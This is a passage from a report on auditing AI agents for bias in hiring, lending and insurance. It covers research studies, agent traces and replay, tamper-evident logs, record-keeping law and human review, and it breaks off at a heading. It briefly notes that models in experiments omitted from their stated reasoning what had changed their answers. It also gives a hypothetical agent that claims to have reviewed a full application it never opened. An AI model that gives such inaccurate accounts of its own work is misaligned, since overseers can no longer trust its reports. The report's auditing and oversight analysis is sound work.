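An early draft of the study compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores among the six versions of a profile with the average difference between two identical runs. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, and the researchers took this as evidence of substantial disparity. They later proved that nearly all of this difference came from comparing the spread of six scores with the spread of two.

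Adding another score to a set can widen the range but never narrow it, so six random scores tend to be further apart than two. To find out by how much, let *F*(*x*) be the probability that a score is at most *x*. The range of *k* scores includes the point *x* unless all *k* scores are at or below *x*, which has probability *F*(*x*)<sup>*k*</sup>, or all are above it, which has probability (1 − *F*(*x*))<sup>*k*</sup>. Adding up the remaining probability over every possible *x* gives the expected range:

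E[*R<sub>k</sub>*] = ∫ [1 − *F*(*x*)<sup>*k*</sup> − (1 − *F*(*x*))<sup>*k*</sup>] d*x*

If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is 1.128*σ* for two scores and 2.534*σ* for six, which is 2.25 times as large. So if two identical runs differ by 4 points on average, the highest and lowest of six groups will differ by about 9 points on average, even if the model treats all six alike.

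The same thing happens with yes-or-no decisions. If a model approves 10% of cases at random, two runs disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), but six runs include at least one disagreement 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶ − 0.1⁶), which is 2.6 times as often.

The solution is to compare the spread across six groups with the spread that six identical runs would produce. In the researchers' 40 sets of results, the original comparison put 32 above the noise floor, and the corrected one put 10 above it. Most of those 10 came from Llama, which often gave nearly the same score every time, so the noise was too small for a reliable comparison.

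Ordinary variation can also hide a small but consistent bias. To look for one, the researchers shuffled the group labels within each profile 10,000 times and checked whether the real group averages differed more than the shuffled ones. This test can detect a two-point loss for one group on most profiles, even when ordinary variation on any single profile is larger than two points.

### A small effect in hiring

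After correcting for the number of tests, Morla and colleagues found consistent group differences in 4 of 34 combinations of model, domain and condition. All four were in hiring, two from Sonnet and one each from Fable and Llama. In each, white men's names had the lowest average score, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. The standard deviation of the group effect was only 0.16 to 0.31 times that of the variation between identical runs.

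In one of the 34 combinations, the model also failed the four-fifths rule. When Sonnet decided immediately, it advanced 50.0% of the applications with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.774. This evidence is limited because it comes from 24 invented profiles. The researchers think the direction of the effect is the finding a new study would be most likely to overturn.

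The test could easily have missed a moderate bias. With 24 hiring profiles and two runs of each, it had a 98% chance of detecting a bias of 0.8 standard deviations against one group, but only a 66% chance of detecting a bias of 0.5. The researchers recommend using 36 profiles with three runs of each.

Requests for information are the closest the benchmark comes to the insurer's email about the gap. Haiku requested information in 10 of 60 hiring cases with Black women's names and 5 of 60 with white women's names. In the shuffling test, differences of this size among the six groups were well within chance (p = 0.78). The choice of model affected the number of requests far more than the applicant's name did. Llama requested information in 42% to 50% of its hiring cases, while Haiku's rates for the six groups ranged from 8% to 17%.

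The main limitation is that every decision was a single call to a model, and no tool ever ran. A model that requested information received none and decided anyway, and the debate took place inside one answer. The benchmark showed no general rise in disparity in the conditions meant to be more like an agent's work. We can infer little from this about the five-step example, because the benchmark had no second step at which a gap could compound.

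### Bias that arises between agents

Other researchers have tested systems in which several models exchange messages. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) formed groups of three language models and had them judge people's credit risk or whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The models read one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own, for up to five rounds. The researchers measured bias as the difference in accuracy between men and women, and tried two formats for the discussion:

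| Models in the group | Bias of each model alone | Bias after discussion (two formats) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133, 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092, 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080, 0.099 |

*These results are for predictions of income.*

The first group was more biased than any of its members, and the second was less biased than any of its members. Discussion usually reduced the accuracy gap slightly, by a median of 3% for income and 8% for credit. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% for income and 45% for credit. Madigan and colleagues conclude that a company must test the whole system, because tests of the individual models do not predict how the group will behave.

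That advice is sound, but the figures in the table are less certain than they look. The income test used 488 people. If about a third were women, a change of 0.02 in the gap could come from different answers about three or four women. Some of the largest percentage increases may also reflect very small starting gaps. A difference in accuracy also does not show which sex benefited from the mistakes.

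*When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) studied a system closer to the insurer's. One agent represented the employer and saw only the job posting, and the other represented the candidate and saw only the CV. They exchanged questions and evidence, and then fixed rules decided whether the application passed. On 191 borderline applications, the pass rate was 4.5% when GPT-5.5 decided in a single call and 26.2% when two GPT-5.5 agents discussed the case.

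The researchers then lowered the single-call threshold until both methods passed the same number of applications. The single call passed 43 applications in all three runs and the two agents passed 36 in all three, but only 24 were on both lists. An employer that switched methods could end up interviewing many different people without any change in its pass rate or even its impact ratio.

When Gao and Jiang repeated the runs with two agents, all 24 applications that had been on both lists passed three more times, but only 7 of the 12 that had been on the two-agent list alone did. They didn't compare demographic groups, but an auditor doing a paired test who runs each name only once could mistake this kind of variation for bias.

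### An agent that calls real tools

The best example of a test of an agent that really uses tools comes from medicine. In *DUCX*, Xu, Jin and Li (2026) studied MedRAX, an agent that answers multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. It can call several tools, including one that identifies likely diseases, one that outlines parts of the image and one that writes a report. They ran it with five different language models on 4,500 questions about patients of known sex and age.

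To look for bias, the researchers compared the agent's accuracy between groups in the cases where it used a particular tool. For each group, they calculated how often each tool followed every other tool, then subtracted one group's figures from the other's. They also compared the wording and quality of the agent's answers between groups.

The agent took different steps for different patients. For example, it was more likely to make repeated calls to the tool that locates findings in the image when the patient was older or male. When the agent used the outlining tool, the accuracy gap between groups reached 50%. The gaps in overall accuracy were much smaller. With the model Qwen3, for instance, accuracy on one set of questions differed by 2.6 percentage points between younger and older patients.

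The largest gap does not prove that the outlining tool is biased. The agent decides when to call it, so the men and women in those cases may have had different illnesses or harder questions. If the agent rarely called the tool, a few answers could also produce a large gap. Xu and colleagues, like Veldanda, ignored the direction of the gaps, which inflates the average. The study's method is more useful than its results. An auditor could make the same table of transitions for the insurer's agent and see, for instance, whether a register check follows the first reading more often for one group than for another.

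### Auditing a log of actions

An auditor can also start from the actions an agent has already taken. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) demonstrates this on an invented log of 6,000 loan accounts. The imaginary agent reads repayment histories and proposes actions, such as sending a reminder, passing the debt to a collector or freezing the account. The lender does not store its customers' gender, but the agent guesses it from their names.

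The agent proposed an adverse action for 36.9% of the accounts it took to be women's and 31.2% of those it took to be men's. This 5.7-point gap proves little by itself, since one group might have had more trouble repaying. The audit therefore divided the accounts into ten bands by risk, compared the two groups within each band, and averaged the ten gaps, which gave 6.0 points. In a statistical model that held risk constant, the agent's guess about gender had a weight of 0.36, close to the 0.35 that the researchers had built into the log.

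The agent guessed wrong for 902 accounts, and 314 of those had an adverse action. Darapaneni and colleagues overstate the harm by counting all 314 as people harmed by a wrong inference. About a third of all accounts had an adverse action, so most of the 314 would probably have had one anyway.

The demonstration shows that the method can recover a bias of known size, but real logs are harder to audit. The researchers knew each account's true risk because they had invented it, whereas a lender has only an estimate, which may be biased. The audit also relies on finding the agent's guess about gender in its written reasoning, but the reasoning may omit that guess, as in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests.

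The insurer could use the same approach to check whether the agent emails men and women with similar files equally often. It should not use the agent's assessment to decide which files are similar. If the agent underrates women, the insurer would be comparing women with men whose files are weaker, and the results would understate the bias.

### Which small choices to audit

A long run may contain dozens of choices, possibly more than an auditor has time to test. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for bias in everyday decisions and asked members of the public which cases most deserved review.

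They had GPT-5.4 write scenarios, each with two reasonable options, based on a US survey of how people spend their time. The model then chose an option while playing 20 different characters from each demographic group. The researchers collected 506 scenarios in which the choices differed significantly by race, gender identity or political ideology. For example, in 20 scenarios that offered a formal and an informal channel, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters.

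Alexander and colleagues warn that such choices could add up if a personal agent made them for a real user. It might phone a clinic instead of booking online, or text a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate. Each choice is harmless on its own, but together they would leave the user with fewer records if she later needed a refund or wanted to appeal. An applicant's own agent could do the same when dealing with an employer, and the employer's audit would not detect it.

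The 506 cases do not show how common such bias is, because the researchers were searching for it and tried up to four scenarios for each of 804 combinations of activity and demographic category. With four attempts each and a 5% false positive rate, about 150 combinations could produce a "significant" difference by chance, so chance cannot explain most of the cases. Two other models reproduced the order of the groups in more than 92% of the 306 scenarios the researchers repeated. But these models played the same characters, whose personalities and preferences a language model had written, so the stereotypes may be in the characters rather than in the decisions.

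The study also did not test how an agent treats other people, such as a woman applying for a job, because the agent itself played the demographic role. The same is true of *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026), which found that giving agents any of 23 identities could change how well they completed multistep tasks such as shopping or managing a database.

In the public part of the atlas, 500 US adults made 8,010 choices between pairs of cases. When participants saw the same pair, they agreed 52.9% of the time, only slightly more than chance. As a group, they prioritized high-stakes decisions and cases where every character from a group chose the same option. For race and gender, the size of the gap made little difference to their choices. Some participants dismissed a gap because it matched a stereotype they believed, so an auditor could use public opinion to find cases to examine,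 but not to rule any out.

The insurer could reasonably order its tests by what is at stake. It should first test the choices that can end an application, such as a request with a deadline, and test the wording of greetings later.

### Running the whole agent in a test

The insurer could run the complete agent on a copy of its systems with invented applicants. It would submit each application many times under different names and count the searches, emails, lookups, closed files and interviews. It would need about 290 runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the agent requests documents in 20% of runs for one group and 30% for another, and more if many runs used the same application. AgentFairBench had 60 observations per group for Haiku's information requests in hiring.

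The test would also need simulated replies, which are hard to get right. Suppose the agent asks 30% of group B and 20% of group A for a document, and a third of the people it asks never answer. Then 10% of group B and 6.7% of group A drop out because of the request. A test with invented applicants can measure how often the agent asks, but the insurer needs records of real applications to know how many people drop out.

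## Records of agent runs and human review

An employer cannot rerun an applicant's case, or explain why her file was closed, unless it has kept a record of what its agent did. Some researchers and regulators therefore want companies to be able to reconstruct an agent's whole run, whereas older rules required them to explain a score. An investigator could then see what the agent read at each step, what it did next and whether anyone approved it.

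### What a trace should contain

For the insurer's hiring agent, a usable trace would include:

- the exact model version and its settings, such as the temperature;
- the instructions, including any text that the surrounding program adds, and the list of tools;
- the inputs, such as the CV and cover letter;
- every tool call and everything the tool returned, with times;
- the text the model wrote between tool calls, because later steps build on it;
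- each approval, with the name of the person and what was on their screen;
- the outcome.

Suppose the applicant with the eighteen-month gap complains that the insurer closed her file unfairly. The trace of her run looks like this:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Run starts, with the model version and version 14 of the instructions |
| Monday 09:01 | Agent opens the CV; the tool returns both pages |
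| Monday 09:02 | Agent checks the professional register; the certificate is valid |
| Monday 09:03 | Agent emails her about the gap and sets a three-day deadline; the mail server accepts the message |
| Thursday 09:03 | Agent checks the inbox; there is no reply |
| Thursday 09:04 | Agent closes the file with the note "no reply"; no approval |

An investigator would work backwards from the closed file. The agent closed it because nobody answered its email, and no one at the insurer checked that step. Before sending the email, the agent had opened the applicant's CV but not her cover letter, which already answered its question by explaining that she took the break to care for her father. The trace also doesn't show whether the email reached her inbox, because a mail server can accept a message that later ends up in a spam folder.

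The investigator would then read the trace of the second applicant, who had the same gap and got an interview. In that run, the agent opened the cover letter first. This suggests a cause, but the two applicants differ in other ways, and the model might have sent the email anyway.

### Rerunning the case with one change

To test the suspected cause, the investigator can replay the run. The program restores everything the agent had seen just before it wrote the email, and the model continues from there. The investigator does this many times without changing anything, then changes one element and repeats it. The results might be:

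| What the investigator changes | Runs in which the agent emails her about the gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62 of 100 |
| Adds the text of the cover letter | 9 of 100 |
| Replaces her name with a man's name | 58 of 100 |

The cover letter makes a large difference. The insurer could fix the problem by having the program give the agent every document at the start. The man's name lowers the figure by four points, but the margin of error for that comparison is about 14 points, so this replay neither shows nor rules out a sex bias. Detecting a real difference of ten points would take about 380 runs of each version.

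The unchanged runs show how much the agent's behavior varies by chance. The agent sends no email in 38% of them, so a single run with the cover letter in which it sent no email would have proved little.

### Where replay fails

Extra runs can account for random variation only while the model is still available. Developers retire their hosted models, sometimes within a year or two, so the version recorded in a trace may be one that nobody can run. Replaying the case on a newer version would not test the model that handled it. An insurer that uses a model with downloadable weights can keep a copy. An insurer that rents a model could negotiate continued access for investigations, or replay a sample of refusals before the model is retired.

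Saved tool results solve only part of the problem of changing websites and databases, because they cover only the requests the agent made in the original run. Once the investigator adds the cover letter, the agent might look up the care charity it mentions, and the trace has no saved page for that search. The live page may have changed since the original run. The investigator can stop the replay there or supply an invented page, but should report which.

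Traces also contain a lot of personal data. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents, lists five places where agents can expose private information: inputs, tool interactions, stored memory, outputs and messages between agents. A full trace could copy data from all five into one file. It may also include other people's data, for example if the agent opened the interview calendar or compared several candidates. Data protection law in the EU and UK does not let a company keep personal data longer than it needs, so the insurer cannot store every trace forever.

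Removing names and documents from the trace protects applicants, but it also removes information an investigator would need to replay the run. It is probably better to keep full traces in a separate store that few people are authorised to use, and to delete them once the period for complaints and lawsuits has passed.

The insurer also has to show that nobody edited the trace after the complaint arrived. A common method uses a hash function *H*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. The fingerprint of each entry includes that of the entry before it:

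*h<sub>i</sub>* = *H*(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ‖ *r<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the text of entry *i*, and ‖ means joining two texts. If someone later changes "no approval" to "approved", every fingerprint from that entry on stops matching. The insurer could still rewrite the whole chain, so it should regularly deposit the latest fingerprint with an outside party. This can prove that the record has not changed since the last deposit, but not that the agent's software recorded everything.

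### Actions and approvals as evidence

Syed and colleagues argue that companies will probably comply with explanation rules for agents by reconstructing "inputs, tool calls, approvals, and outcomes" rather than by presenting the model's chain of thought. They point out that existing laws mostly concern systems and decisions and do not require a transcript of a model's reasoning. They also consider stated reasoning an unreliable audit record, because models in experiments left out what had changed their answers.

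This is a prediction from a literature review, and no regulator or court has tested it on an agent, but the applicant's case supports it. If the model had written "I have reviewed the full application and need more information about the gap", the trace would show that the statement was false, because the agent never opened the cover letter. An investigator can check an action against a mail server or a database, but has no similar way to check a statement about why the model acted.

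The insurer should still keep the reasoning. The model reads its own earlier text at every step, so an accurate replay would be impossible without the reasoning. Some developers give customers only a summary of the reasoning, which leaves a gap in the trace that the insurer cannot fill.

A person who is refused is still owed a short explanation of the reasons, even if there is a trace, because a list of tool calls is hard for most people to use. Someone else can use the trace to check whether the explanation is true.

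### What the law already requires companies to keep

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the Act specifies the minimum contents: when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for hiring systems, whose logs only have to help people identify risks and monitor the system. A vendor could argue that logging an agent's tool calls is enough, even if the log leaves out the documents the tools returned.

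These duties will not apply to hiring systems until December 2027. Syed and colleagues note that the Act has no legal category for agents and that its oversight provisions are easier to interpret for one automated decision than for hundreds of linked ones. The term "agentic AI" appears in the Act only as an example in a list of codes for what its certification bodies are competent to assess.

Colorado's act sets a longer retention period but is vaguer about what the records must contain. Employers must keep records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for at least three years after a decision. These may include version identifiers, changelogs and records of important changes made to reduce risks. Developers must keep similar records for three years and tell their customers about updates likely to affect a system's results.

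The act's examples of records all describe the system rather than individual cases. Those records are nearly enough for a scoring tool, but for the agent they would show only which model and instructions the insurer used in March, not that the agent skipped a cover letter. An employer may need to keep more than the examples anyway. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the traceability provisions in the August draft of the rules could require new commitments from vendors.

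California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, come closer to requiring a record of an agent's run. Employers must keep automated-decision data for four years, which includes data used in or resulting from a system's operation. On a natural reading, this covers the CV, the agent's emails and the results of its searches.

### A rule written for generated prose

California also has a record-keeping rule designed for text, Senate Bill 524, which has been in force since January 2026 and covers police reports that officers write with AI. Software such as Axon's Draft One turns body-camera audio into a draft narrative, which the officer edits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One did not save the original draft. If a report contained an error, nobody could tell whether the software or the officer had introduced it.

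Under SB 524, the report must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign it to confirm that they have reviewed it and that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report. It must also keep a record of who used the software and which recordings it processed. A defence lawyer can then compare the recording, the draft and the report. If the draft includes "he reached for his waistband" but nothing in the recording supports it, the lawyer can ask the officer about it in court.

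The same rule would suit the insurer's writing tool. The insurer would have to keep the paragraph about "questions about commitment" exactly as the model wrote it, along with the CV and any changes the manager made. Keeping only the first draft may not be enough, because a manager who dislikes it can ask for four more and use the last. A hiring rule should therefore cover every version that someone read. SB 524 also does not require agencies to keep the software's instructions, which would matter in a replay.

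For the hiring agent, a first-draft rule would preserve the email about the gap but not the steps around it. The table compares the four rules:

| Rule | Records | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for hiring from December 2027 | Automatic logs of events | Six months |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Records needed to demonstrate compliance, such as version identifiers and changelogs | Three years |
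| California employment regulations | Data used in or resulting from automated decisions | Four years |
| California SB 524, for police reports | First draft, user's identity and source recordings | As long as the final report |

If an applicant in the EU learns about the agent eight months after the insurer rejected her, the insurer may by then have lawfully deleted the logs.

### Agent identifiers and activity logs

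A trace is harder to reconstruct when several companies' agents are involved. The insurer's agent might ask a background-check company's agent to confirm a certificate and receive an answer from a third company's database. Each company has part of the record, and those parts are only useful together if they identify the same agent and case.

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers that show which agent took part in an interaction, along with activity logs and real-time monitoring. A follow-up paper, *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed identifying each instance of a system, so that two runs of one model would have different identifiers. The insurer could then tell which run emailed the applicant.

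An identifier shows where a message came from but not whether its contents are right, as Syed and colleagues point out about cryptographic signatures between agents. If the background-check agent wrongly reports that a certificate has expired, a signature helps the applicant find out which company to complain to.

No accepted standard yet specifies what an agent's log must contain. Syed and colleagues call for a standard comparable to the logs in which operating systems record programs' requests. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC circulated a draft standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, in 2025. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many companies use to monitor software, has published fields for recording models, agents and tool calls. Its 2025 guidance advised against recording the text of prompts and answers by default. That is sensible for privacy, but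 an employer that never changed the setting would know that its agent had sent an email but not what the agent had asked in it.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is also seeking evidence on this through a 37-page call (version 1.0.13) published on 8 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests. The ICO asked for examples of structured logs that record an agent's identity alongside its actions and reveal tampering. It also asked about summaries that show people what an agent did and with whose data, and about how logging can support lawful decisions made in several stages. Rijo reports that it asked about six-part agent IDs as well.

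The document creates no new duties. The answers will inform the ICO's guidance and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

### Colorado's test of human review

Records show what happened, but someone still has to decide whether it was right. Under Colorado's act, a person who receives an adverse outcome can ask for "meaningful human review". The employer must appoint a reviewer with authority to approve, change or override the decision. That reviewer must meet four further conditions:

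The reviewer considers the relevant primary evidence available. For the writing tool, this must mean the CV and cover letter, because rereading the paragraph would only repeat the original mistake. For the agent, it should also include the trace, because the application does not show that the agent set a deadline.

**Training.** The reviewer has training in how to conduct the review. The act does not specify its length or content.

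The hardest condition to verify is that reviewers do not default to the tool's output. A reviewer who upholds 98% of rejections may be careless, or the tool may be right 98% of the time.

**Access to information.** The reviewer can understand the output's intended use, limitations, categories of inputs and "principal factors". The scoring tool's formula contains its principal factors. The insurer can supply a language model's stated reasons, but it would have to rerun the model repeatedly to find out which of them affected the output.

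The US Chamber of Commerce reads the act more narrowly. In its comments on the October draft, Crenshaw wrote that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, and that the draft rule on human review was too prescriptive. Crenshaw's summary of the statute leaves out its provisions on primary evidence and on the information the reviewer must have, as well as its ban on defaulting to the output.

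The act requires employers to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase it does not define. If 600 rejected applicants ask for a review and each review takes 20 minutes, the insurer needs 200 hours of staff time. A review of the agent could take much longer, since the reviewer has to follow a whole run. An employer could therefore argue that reviewing its most complicated system is not commercially reasonable. Regulators should be sceptical of that argument when the employer chose the system to save the same staff time.

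Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that Colorado's attorney general adopted the detailed rules on 19 November. An employer must acknowledge a request for human review within 10 days and complete the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in it. Read strictly, this would stop a reviewer from having a language model summarise a long trace, though an ordinary text search is presumably acceptable. The August draft also required an independent reviewer where feasible, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*.

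The adopted rules also keep a version of the August draft's presumption of influence, which applies to any score or recommendation that the employer reviewed before or during the process. To rebut it, the employer needs evidence of an independent review, including evidence that the decision-maker had enough time for it. Decisions that went against the output also count as evidence. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and sees their AI scores. The employer can probably rebut the presumption, but only if it can prove that this review took place.

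The insurer's manager could therefore read every CV, and the insurer would still have no defence if nobody recorded the review. Staney, who writes for recruiters, doubts that many hiring teams could produce such evidence today. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed in October, proposed that employers record what human reviewers considered. Logging when a reviewer opens each document would be an easy first step, although a file can stay open on a screen while nobody reads it.

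Enforcement may not begin on 1 January. Staney notes that the rules are not yet final, that employers have 60 days to fix a violation, and that a court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a ruling in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI.

### Whether reviewers catch errors in fluent text

Several experiments from 2025 tested people who had the authority and the information to correct an AI system. Biro and colleagues gave 20 US primary care doctors draft replies to patients' messages in a simulated records system. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of these errors on average, and sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

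Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all been trained to use AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training helped, but training did not prevent the errors from lowering scores.

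The effort of making a correction may also affect whether reviewers reject wrong suggestions. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, 2,784 participants checked an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. An employer could cause the same effect by making managers fill in a form only when they overrule the tool.

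None of these experiments involved hiring, and in all of them the researchers knew the right answer. The insurer's manager has a harder task, because no one can look up whether an applicant lacks commitment. And if the paragraph omits the certificate, she can discover that only by opening the CV, not by reading the paragraph more carefully. Colorado's requirement to consider primary evidence therefore seems more useful than its requirement for training.

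It might also help if the manager reads the CV and records her own view before she sees the paragraph, so that she has something to compare it with. She would still need to explain any change of mind, since the paragraph could otherwise replace her first view.

An employer can test its reviewers by occasionally giving them a paragraph with a planted error, such as "uncertified" for someone who has the certificate, and correcting the error before it affects anyone. If reviewers caught 14 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of their detection rate would be 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Even this rough estimate is better evidence of meaningful review than how often reviewers agreed with the tool.

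### When the agent has already acted

A reviewer usually sees a score or a written judgment before anything happens to the applicant. By the time a person reviews the hiring agent's work, the agent may have closed her file, told her so and given the last interview slot to someone else. The reviewer can reopen the file but cannot take the slot back without harming the other candidate. If the insurer fills the job in three weeks and the review finishes on day 45, she may learn only that she should have had an interview.

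Colorado's August draft tried to limit this by requiring employers, where possible, to suspend the adverse outcome during a review. The law firm Ogletree Deakins described a similar pause while an employer corrects wrong personal data. For a closed file, suspension could mean keeping one interview slot open until the deadline for requesting a review. This is practical for an employer with frequent vacancies but would probably be difficult for a small company hiring one person.

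The employer can also require a manager's approval before the agent acts. Suppose the agent takes six actions for each of 150 applicants. Approving all 900 at 30 seconds each would take seven and a half hours, and the manager would soon start approving actions without reading them. Syed and colleagues list this "approval fatigue" as a weakness of systems that rely on human approval. If the manager approved only the 142 closed files, she could spend three minutes on each and finish in about seven hours.

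Those three minutes would be wasted if her screen showed only "no reply, close file?", since she would almost always agree. She needs to see the email, the deadline and the documents the agent had not opened. Better still, the insurer could require approval for any message that can end an application if nobody answers it. The agent could send reminders and book rooms without asking, because mistakes there are easy to undo.

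### The UK regulator's position

The ICO does not accept an agent's independence as a defence. "The fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance," Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said on 8 October (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO had taken the same view in *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its January report on agents. Agents are not legal entities, and organisations remain responsible for how they use personal information, even if they try to blame the software for errors.

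For the insurer, this means "the agent closed the file" describes what happened without shifting responsibility. The position is less clear about which company is responsible when the insurer, a software vendor and a model developer each control part of a run. The call for evidence asks what developers should tell their customers to make each company's role clear.

The ICO has also found that many employers using automated recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions", as quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. These employers had fewer safeguards than the law requires, partly because they did not realise that their decisions were solely automated. An employer whose recruiters move an agent's choices forward "almost blindly", as one recruiter did in the interview study by Surati and colleagues, could easily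 make the same mistake.

The ICO has not yet explained in detail what a lawful review of an agent's run involves. Its guidance on AI and automated decisions was still forthcoming when it published *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, on 13 November.

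## How banks validate models, and the rules for AI agents

A system may be bad even if a reviewer agrees with it in every case she sees. Banks use a separate process, called validation, to check whether a model is right across thousands of cases. US regulators issued joint guidance on validation in 2011. In April 2026 they replaced that guidance with a version that expressly excludes generative AI and AI agents.

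### How a bank validates a score

Suppose the lender has fitted its four-factor scorecard to past loans, so that each point total corresponds to a probability that the borrower will default within a year. The Federal Reserve's April 2026 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

Conceptual soundness concerns the model's design, assumptions and data. A validator would ask why the lender chose these four factors, whether it verified the applicants' incomes, and whether all the past loans were made when unemployment was low. The lender has no repayment records for people it refused, so the validator would also ask how it estimated their risk. When a model's theory is hard to assess, the agencies accept other evidence, such as a comparison with a different model.

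Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. Suppose the scorecard gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default, so 50 defaults were expected, but 80 borrowers (8%) defaulted. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 6.9, so 80 is more than four standard deviations too high. If the model were correct, fewer than one in 10,000 groups of this size would have 80 or more defaults. Eight defaults among 100 borrowers would be weak evidence against the model, because even if it were correct, about 13% of groups that size would have eight or more.

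If the lender earns 4% on each $10,000 loan after other costs, and loses 60% of the loan when a borrower defaults, this error turns an expected profit of $100,000 on the group into a loss of $80,000.

The validator then has to find out why. Defaults are not independent, since a recession makes them all more likely. If the rate rose in the same proportion for safe and risky borrowers, the scorecard still ranks people correctly, and the lender can recalibrate it by raising every predicted probability. But suppose 200 of the loans came through a new broker and 40 of those defaulted (20%), while the other 800 defaulted at the predicted 5%. Raising everyone's probability would overcharge the other borrowers for the broker's bad loans. The lender should instead stop using the scorecard for the broker's customers until it has a better one.

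The lender has to wait a year for these results, so it also monitors the model for earlier signs of trouble. A common measure, the population stability index, compares the share of applicants in each score band now (*a<sub>i</sub>*) with the share when the lender built the model (*e<sub>i</sub>*):

PSI = Σ<sub>i</sub> (*a<sub>i</sub>* − *e<sub>i</sub>*) ln(*a<sub>i</sub>*/*e<sub>i</sub>*)

If the low, middle and high bands used to hold 30%, 40% and 30% of applicants and now hold 45%, 35% and 20%, the index is 0.11. By the usual rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 is stable and anything above 0.25 is a large shift. At 0.11, the lender should look at who is now applying, even though none of these applicants has defaulted yet.

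The agencies also want "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are objective and have enough standing to get a model changed. *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, from the consultancy Management Solutions, notes that the new text puts more weight on the quality of this review than on strict organisational independence.

A validated score can still be unfair. The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and a bank can avoid those while treating some customers badly. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 borrowers had defaulted, 42 of the 700 in group A (6%) and 8 of the 300 in group B (2.7%). The total matches the prediction, but group B paid interest for more risk than it posed.

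### Why memos and negotiations are harder to check

A language model's credit memo, such as the earlier one about "limited financial discipline", doesn't predict a specific default rate, so the lender can't test it against an actual rate of 8%. Conceptual soundness is also harder to assess, because the lender usually can't inspect the developer's training data.

The lender could test the phrase by generating memos for 1,000 old loans with known results. If 18 of the 200 borrowers whose memos doubted their discipline had defaulted (9%), compared with 32 of the other 800 (4%), the phrase would have some predictive value. It might only repeat what the card balances already show, so the lender should compare borrowers with similar balances. Someone also has to decide whether "has relied on credit in the past" expresses the same doubt. The test doesn't cover how the loan officer uses the memo,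 and the officer might ignore the phrase or give it far too much weight.

An agent that negotiates with borrowers who have fallen behind on payments is even harder to validate. It might offer one borrower half payments for six months, ask another for proof of income and send a third to a debt collector. If the first borrower repays 70% of her debt, nobody knows what she would have repaid on other terms.

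The lender could run a trial, assigning 1,000 borrowers at random to the agent and 1,000 to its staff. Suppose 62% of the agent's borrowers and 58% of the staff's kept up their payments for six months. The margin of error on that four-point difference is about 4.3 points, so even a trial this large would not establish that the agent gets more borrowers to keep up their payments. A clear difference would still not be enough to show that the agent does the job better, because an agent can raise repayments by pressing people who then cannot pay their rent.

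A vendor may also update or retire the underlying model while the lender waits for results, so a twelve-month default rate may describe a version that is no longer in use. The lender could track how often the agent offers each kind of plan and treat a sudden change as a warning, but it would still have to find out whether the old pattern or the new one was better.

### What the April guidance leaves out

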